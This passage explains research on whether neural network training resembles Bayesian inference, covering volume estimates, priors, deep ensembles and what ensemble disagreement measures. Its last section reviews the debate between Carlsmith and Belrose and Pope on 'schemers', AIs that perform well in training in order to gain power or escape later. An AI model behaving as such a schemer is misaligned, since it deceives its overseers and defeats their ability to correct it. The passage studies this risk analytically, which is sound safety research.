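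To estimate the neighbourhood's size, they choose a random direction, move away from the trained weights until the divergence reaches the limit, and record the distance r. With n weights, the neighbourhood's ordinary volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. To estimate the probability that starting weights fall inside the neighbourhood, they integrate the Gaussian density of those weights along each direction.

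A few directions in which the neighbourhood extends very far can dominate the average, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid that extends a distance of 1 along half of its axes and 0.01 along the other half. In high dimensions, nearly every random direction gives r ≈ 0.014, but a sphere of the same volume has radius 0.1. With 1,000 weights, a typical volume estimate would be too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁴⁹.

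Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often and correct for this in the average. They identify flat directions using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam keeps. This produced larger estimates, which are probably more accurate because the method rarely overestimates the volume by much. They still don't know how close the estimates are to the true values.

For Pythia with 31 million weights, the estimated probability of randomly sampling weights near one particular setting is about one in 10^360,000,000. The probability of sampling the function is higher, because the same function also occurs at other settings, such as those with the hidden units in a different order.

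Comparisons between networks are more informative than a single estimate. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, and "poisoned" one by also training it to make mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume was the larger of the two for much of training and fell below the other's after about 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation images and the separate set also diverged strongly.

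This is consistent with the volume hypothesis, but the experiment included only one way of producing a bad network, and it measured the region around the trained weights rather than how often training reaches it. Scherlis and Belrose think real training is unlikely to sample exactly from the posterior. They find a weaker claim more plausible, which is that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's prior volume, while the distribution within the region can differ from the posterior.

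### What small experiments say about large models

Peleg and Hein disproved the general claim that any search that fits the data generalises as well as SGD. Pakman and colleagues showed that random sampling can still learn a good deal, since it reached 75 per cent accuracy on a ten-class task where guessing gives 10 per cent. These small experiments don't measure how much of a large model's performance comes from its architecture and how much from its training.

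The advantage of gradient training in Pakman and colleagues' experiments could keep shrinking beyond 600 images or level off, so extrapolating to larger datasets is risky. Mingard and colleagues found almost no difference in average error with 10,000 images, but they used a two-class task and an infinite-width approximation. That approximation leaves out the features that a finite network learns during training, which may matter more on harder tasks.

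For language models, it is unclear even how to define the test. Their training loss usually stays well above zero, so guess and check would need a threshold for acceptable loss, and the result could depend on that threshold. They also have so many possible outputs that two training runs would almost never produce exactly the same function. Comparing function probabilities would therefore require grouping similar functions, and the choice of groups could affect how well training and random sampling appear to agree.

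Comparing optimisers with each other is easier. If two optimisers use the same architecture, data and distribution of starting weights, but their distributions over functions are some distance apart, at least one of those distributions must be at least half that distance from the posterior. This gives a lower limit on the mismatch with the posterior without random sampling, although the true mismatch could be much larger.

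As a more direct measurement, Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. That volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, so researchers could compare it with the volume of trained weights that show the same behaviour.

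## What plays the part of the prior when training is read as inference

The experiments with random sampling all used the distribution of random weights as the prior. Bayes' rule allows other priors, so even if trained networks don't match the resulting posterior, training could still be sampling from the posterior of a different prior. The choice of prior matters a great deal on the zero-loss set, because all the solutions there fit the data equally well.

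### When the likelihood is constant

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues have a short proof that the data can't change a prior confined to such a set. Suppose that a prior P(w) puts all its probability on weight settings with the same positive likelihood c. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | data) = c × P(w) / P(data).

The denominator is the average likelihood under the prior, which is also c, so the two cancel and the posterior equals the prior. In the two-weight model, the data point leaves any prior over t on the hyperbola ab = 1 unchanged.

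An ordinary prior over the whole plane assigns zero probability to the hyperbola, so to find the noiseless posterior we have to condition on nearly perfect fits and let the tolerance shrink to zero. The result depends on the width of the low-loss valley as well as on the prior density. The earlier formula for the posterior over t needed no correction for width, but in other models a wider valley can give one perfect fit more posterior probability than another. The width depends on how strongly the weights affect the outputs at the training inputs, not on how well the solution fits.

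### The starting weights and the architecture

The initialisation distribution is a natural candidate for the prior because it is fixed before training begins. In the earlier comparisons, using it as the prior gave the right answer for linear regression with equal starting variances, but not for the two-weight model.

The architecture also shapes the prior, because some functions correspond to many more weight settings than others. For example, the model abx + c has 27 possible settings if each of its three weights can be −1, 0 or 1. Seven of them fit the data point x = 1, y = 1. Five of these have ab = 0 and c = 1 and compute the constant function f(x) = 1. The other two have ab = 1 and c = 0 and compute f(x) = x. A uniform prior over weights therefore gives the constant function a posterior probability of 71 per cent, while a uniform prior over the functions the model can compute gives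 it 50 per cent.

Gradient flow can strengthen or reverse this preference. If we let the weights vary continuously and start all three very close to zero, a and b hardly move while c grows to about 1, so nearly every run ends close to the constant function. If we start from (a, b, c) = (10, 0, 0) instead, ab grows about 100 times as fast as c, and the result is approximately f(x) = 0.99x + 0.01. A prior that reproduced both results would have to depend on the training procedure and its starting point as well as the architecture.

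### Priors defined by the training procedure

We would learn nothing about training by defining the prior as the distribution of solutions that training finds, because any procedure that always reaches zero loss would then sample exactly from the posterior. Its prior would lie entirely on the zero-loss set and so equal its own posterior. This holds for gradient flow and SGD with label noise when they end on the set, and even for a procedure that always returns the worst solution there.

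It also makes the prior depend on the data. If the target in the two-weight model changes from 1 to 2, the solutions move to the hyperbola ab = 2, where the old prior has zero probability. A stricter test requires one prior, fixed in advance, to give the right solution distribution for every dataset.

Gradient flow in the two-weight model passes this test, although the prior isn't the Gaussian that supplies the starting weights. Under the prior that works, D = a² − b² has the same distribution as at initialisation, the product ab is independent of D, and a coin flip sets the overall sign of the weights. The data give information only about ab, so the posterior leaves the distribution of D unchanged. Gradient flow does the same for every target, because it conserves D whatever the data. Under the original Gaussian, D and ab tend to be large together, so learning ab also gives information about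 D.

GD with finite steps fails the test. The data points (1, 1) and (2, 2) both require ab = 1, so with noiseless data any fixed prior over the weights gives the same posterior for both. But at any given weights, the gradient of the loss is four times as large for the second point. From a = 2, b = 1 with η = 0.1, GD ends at t ≈ 0.59 on the first point and t ≈ 0.50 on the second. If every run starts there, no single prior can produce both results unless it depends on the training inputs. Very wide networks trained in every layer have the same problem.

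Claims about generalisation also require the prior to be fixed before the examples are drawn, because the earlier argument that guess and check can generalise depends on the prior probability of the correct function. If we could choose the prior afterwards, we could give all its probability to whatever function training found, declare that function correct, and appear to prove that even a badly overfitted network generalises.

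Appeals to simplicity can have a similar gap. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note that theorems in classical learning theory link the simplicity of a whole class of models to a small difference between training and test error. Newer explanations of deep learning instead apply the word "simple" to the individual solution that training tends to find, for example because its weights are small. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to good generalisation, so calling it simplicity makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle. In the earlier regression with input (1, 2), both the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights and the sparse one could count as simple, but they make different predictions.

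### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging with a prior learned from the data, an approach known as empirical Bayes.

One version of empirical Bayes chooses the prior that gives the data the highest marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it can't exceed the likelihood of the best-fitting weights. It reaches that maximum only if the prior puts all its probability on weights that fit the data as well as possible. An ensemble of M perfectly trained networks defines such a prior, with probability 1/M on each network's weights. Since the likelihood is the same at all M points, the posterior equals the prior, and averaging the networks' predictions is the same as averaging over the posterior.

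By the same reasoning, a prior that puts all its probability on one network that fits the data perfectly also maximises the marginal likelihood, and its posterior has no uncertainty. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer 20 networks to one, or varied networks to identical ones. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are optimal in this sense, and that such priors could be considered so strong that they "trivialize Bayesian inference".

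The result also depends on the networks fitting equally well. Suppose two classifiers have average training losses of 0.010 and 0.011 on 50,000 images. Their total losses differ by 50, so the likelihood of the first is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times that of the second. If their prior probabilities are equal, the first network has almost all the posterior probability, but a deep ensemble would still weight the two equally. With cross-entropy, there may be no best-fitting weights unless something limits their size.

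Critics use a fixed prior instead, and object that even an infinite ensemble doesn't converge to the posterior. McAfee and Barnes (2025) summarise the argument in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, citing work by Wild and colleagues and by D'Angelo and Fortuin. Training with weight decay leads each network to a local peak of the posterior density. Adding networks finds more peaks but never fills in the probability around and between them. In the two-weight model with weak weight decay, an infinite ensemble trained to convergence consists of two balanced solutions, one on each branch, whereas the posterior for the corresponding Gaussian prior is spread along the whole hyperbola.

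The two views don't contradict each other, because one fits the prior to the data and the other fixes it beforehand. A third view, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues attribute to Wilson and Izmailov, is that ensembles approximate the average over an ordinary posterior. Experiments can test this third view, but not the empirical Bayes result.

### Comparisons with Bayesian sampling

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran the most ambitious test, which also took the most computation. They sampled the posteriors of neural networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which proposes new weights by simulating a particle moving over the loss surface. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these runs needed more than 60 million passes through CIFAR-10, and that later work has questioned whether the samples covered the whole posterior. According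 to Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, the 2021 results suggest that the predictions of deep ensembles can be close to those of the posterior.

Jordahn and colleagues tested a less expensive idea. If an ensemble has the right peaks but lacks the spread around them, replacing each network with a small distribution of networks should improve it. They trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, using two sets of photographs, a set of film reviews and a set of molecules. They then built ensembles of up to 20 networks and added the spread in three ways:

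- SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD visits when it continues from the trained network at a constant learning rate.
- The last-layer Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the last layer's weights, using the curvature of the loss.
- The flow method starts from the Laplace approximation and reshapes it, so that it no longer has to be Gaussian.

They also tried SWA, which uses only the centre of the SWAG distribution and so adds no spread. The table gives each method's average rank, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), by the log probability it assigned to the test data.

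| Method | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Laplace with flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The added spread helped single networks, but with 10 or more networks, plain ensembles did best. When Jordahn and colleagues shrank the spread in their image classifiers, the larger ensembles' predictions improved in all but one case. Ensembles with added spread were slightly better at detecting data unlike the training set, but they usually made worse predictions on ordinary test data.

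These results don't show that the exact posterior would predict worse than an ensemble, because all three methods approximate it crudely and two of them model uncertainty only in the last layer. Jordahn and colleagues also tuned each network's spread separately, which may have made the combined predictions underconfident.

For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the loss of an ensemble's averaged prediction can't exceed the average loss of its members. This doesn't depend on any Bayesian interpretation, so an ensemble can predict well even if its members are poor samples from the posterior.

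### What disagreement measures

Many applications estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between ensemble members, but the members can agree on a prediction that the data don't determine. In the three-weight model, the data point x = 1, y = 1 allows any prediction at x = 2, yet nearly every network predicts about 1 there if all its weights start close to zero. Training more networks from similar starting weights would make this prediction look more certain without adding evidence for it.

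Networks can also disagree when the correct Bayesian answer is fixed. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn to carry out Bayesian inference by training on many artificial datasets drawn from a known prior. Given a new dataset, the network should output the posterior's prediction, which already includes all the uncertainty due to limited data. Only one output is correct, so if two such networks disagree on data from this prior, at least one is wrong.

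In a test where extensive sampling could estimate the correct output, the networks came very close to it. But separately trained networks disagreed somewhat, especially in situations rare in the training data, and larger models didn't remove the disagreement. Averaging the networks' predictions consistently helped, while sampling weights around a trained network added little.

Hülskamp and colleagues split the networks' average error into a part that averaging their predictions removes and a part that all the networks share. Disagreement between the networks reflects only the first part. Suppose the correct probability of an event is 0.5. If two networks give it probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, they disagree, but their average is correct. If both give it 0.8, they agree, but their average is still wrong.

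A similar identity holds for the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Whatever the outcome, the variance of the members' predictions equals how much better the ensemble's score is than the members' average score. The variance therefore doesn't measure the ensemble's own error.

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble can still help detect inputs unlike the training data. McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles of 100 networks on climate simulations to predict El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, up to two years ahead. As simulated climate change made conditions less like the training data, the networks disagreed more and their errors grew. Each network also predicted how random the outcomes would be, but this was a less reliable guide under these conditions. The usefulness of disagreement here doesn't make the spread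 of predictions a posterior distribution.

### Counting the goals a model could have

The choice of prior also matters in a debate about AI safety. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training could produce a "schemer", an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. If such a strategy works, a schemer and an AI that simply wants to do its task could both perform well in training, so training scores wouldn't distinguish them.

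One reason to expect schemers is a counting argument. If good performance in training helps an AI gain power, then many different long-term goals would motivate it to perform well, such as making as many paperclips as possible over all time, or as many staples. An AI that isn't scheming needs a goal much more closely tied to what training rewards. So most of the possible AIs that perform well are schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

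Carlsmith doubts the last step, because it treats SGD as equally likely to select each of these models. To show how this could go wrong, he imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. A uniform draw would then almost always give a schemer. But if each training step can halve the set of possible goals, a bias towards non-schemers equivalent to 100 extra steps would cancel this advantage, and a large training run has many more steps than that. Carlsmith therefore relies on a looser argument, that we should take scheming seriously because many goals would lead to it and we don't know which goals SGD favours. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed AI that understands its own training and is trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

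In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the training problems. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong, yet the trained network generalised. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities gives no reason to expect schemers, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

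The addition example counts every function once, but drawing weights at random can strongly favour functions with few test errors, as experiments by Mingard and colleagues showed. Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay similarly point out that simpler functions correspond to more settings of the weights. The example therefore rules out a uniform prior over functions, but not every argument that weighs solutions by their probability.

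Good generalisation on ordinary test problems is also not strong evidence against scheming, because a schemer that wants to pass its tests would answer them correctly too. To estimate how likely a schemer is, we would need to know how much probability training gives to each kind of goal, which neither count provides.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the difficulty to Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints uniformly on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre uniformly, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint uniformly inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we say how we choose the chord. The same applies to a random AI goal, since we could count goals, functions or weights.

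Belrose and Pope also argue that training disfavours schemers, because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on noticing a chance to escape. Since this claim is about which solutions training favours, evidence about training could support or undermine it. But they set out the argument only briefly, and we can't work out how likely a schemer is from a preference for gradual functions alone.

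Carlsmith also considers the path that training takes. So many goals would motivate scheming that one of them may be close to the AI's existing goal, and a small change to the weights might be enough to reach it. But earlier training may have brought the AI close to an intended goal. SGD also has to move in small steps that each improve performance, and it isn't clear that the steps towards becoming a schemer would do so. Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection, but doesn't rule out that a network with so many weights has such a path.
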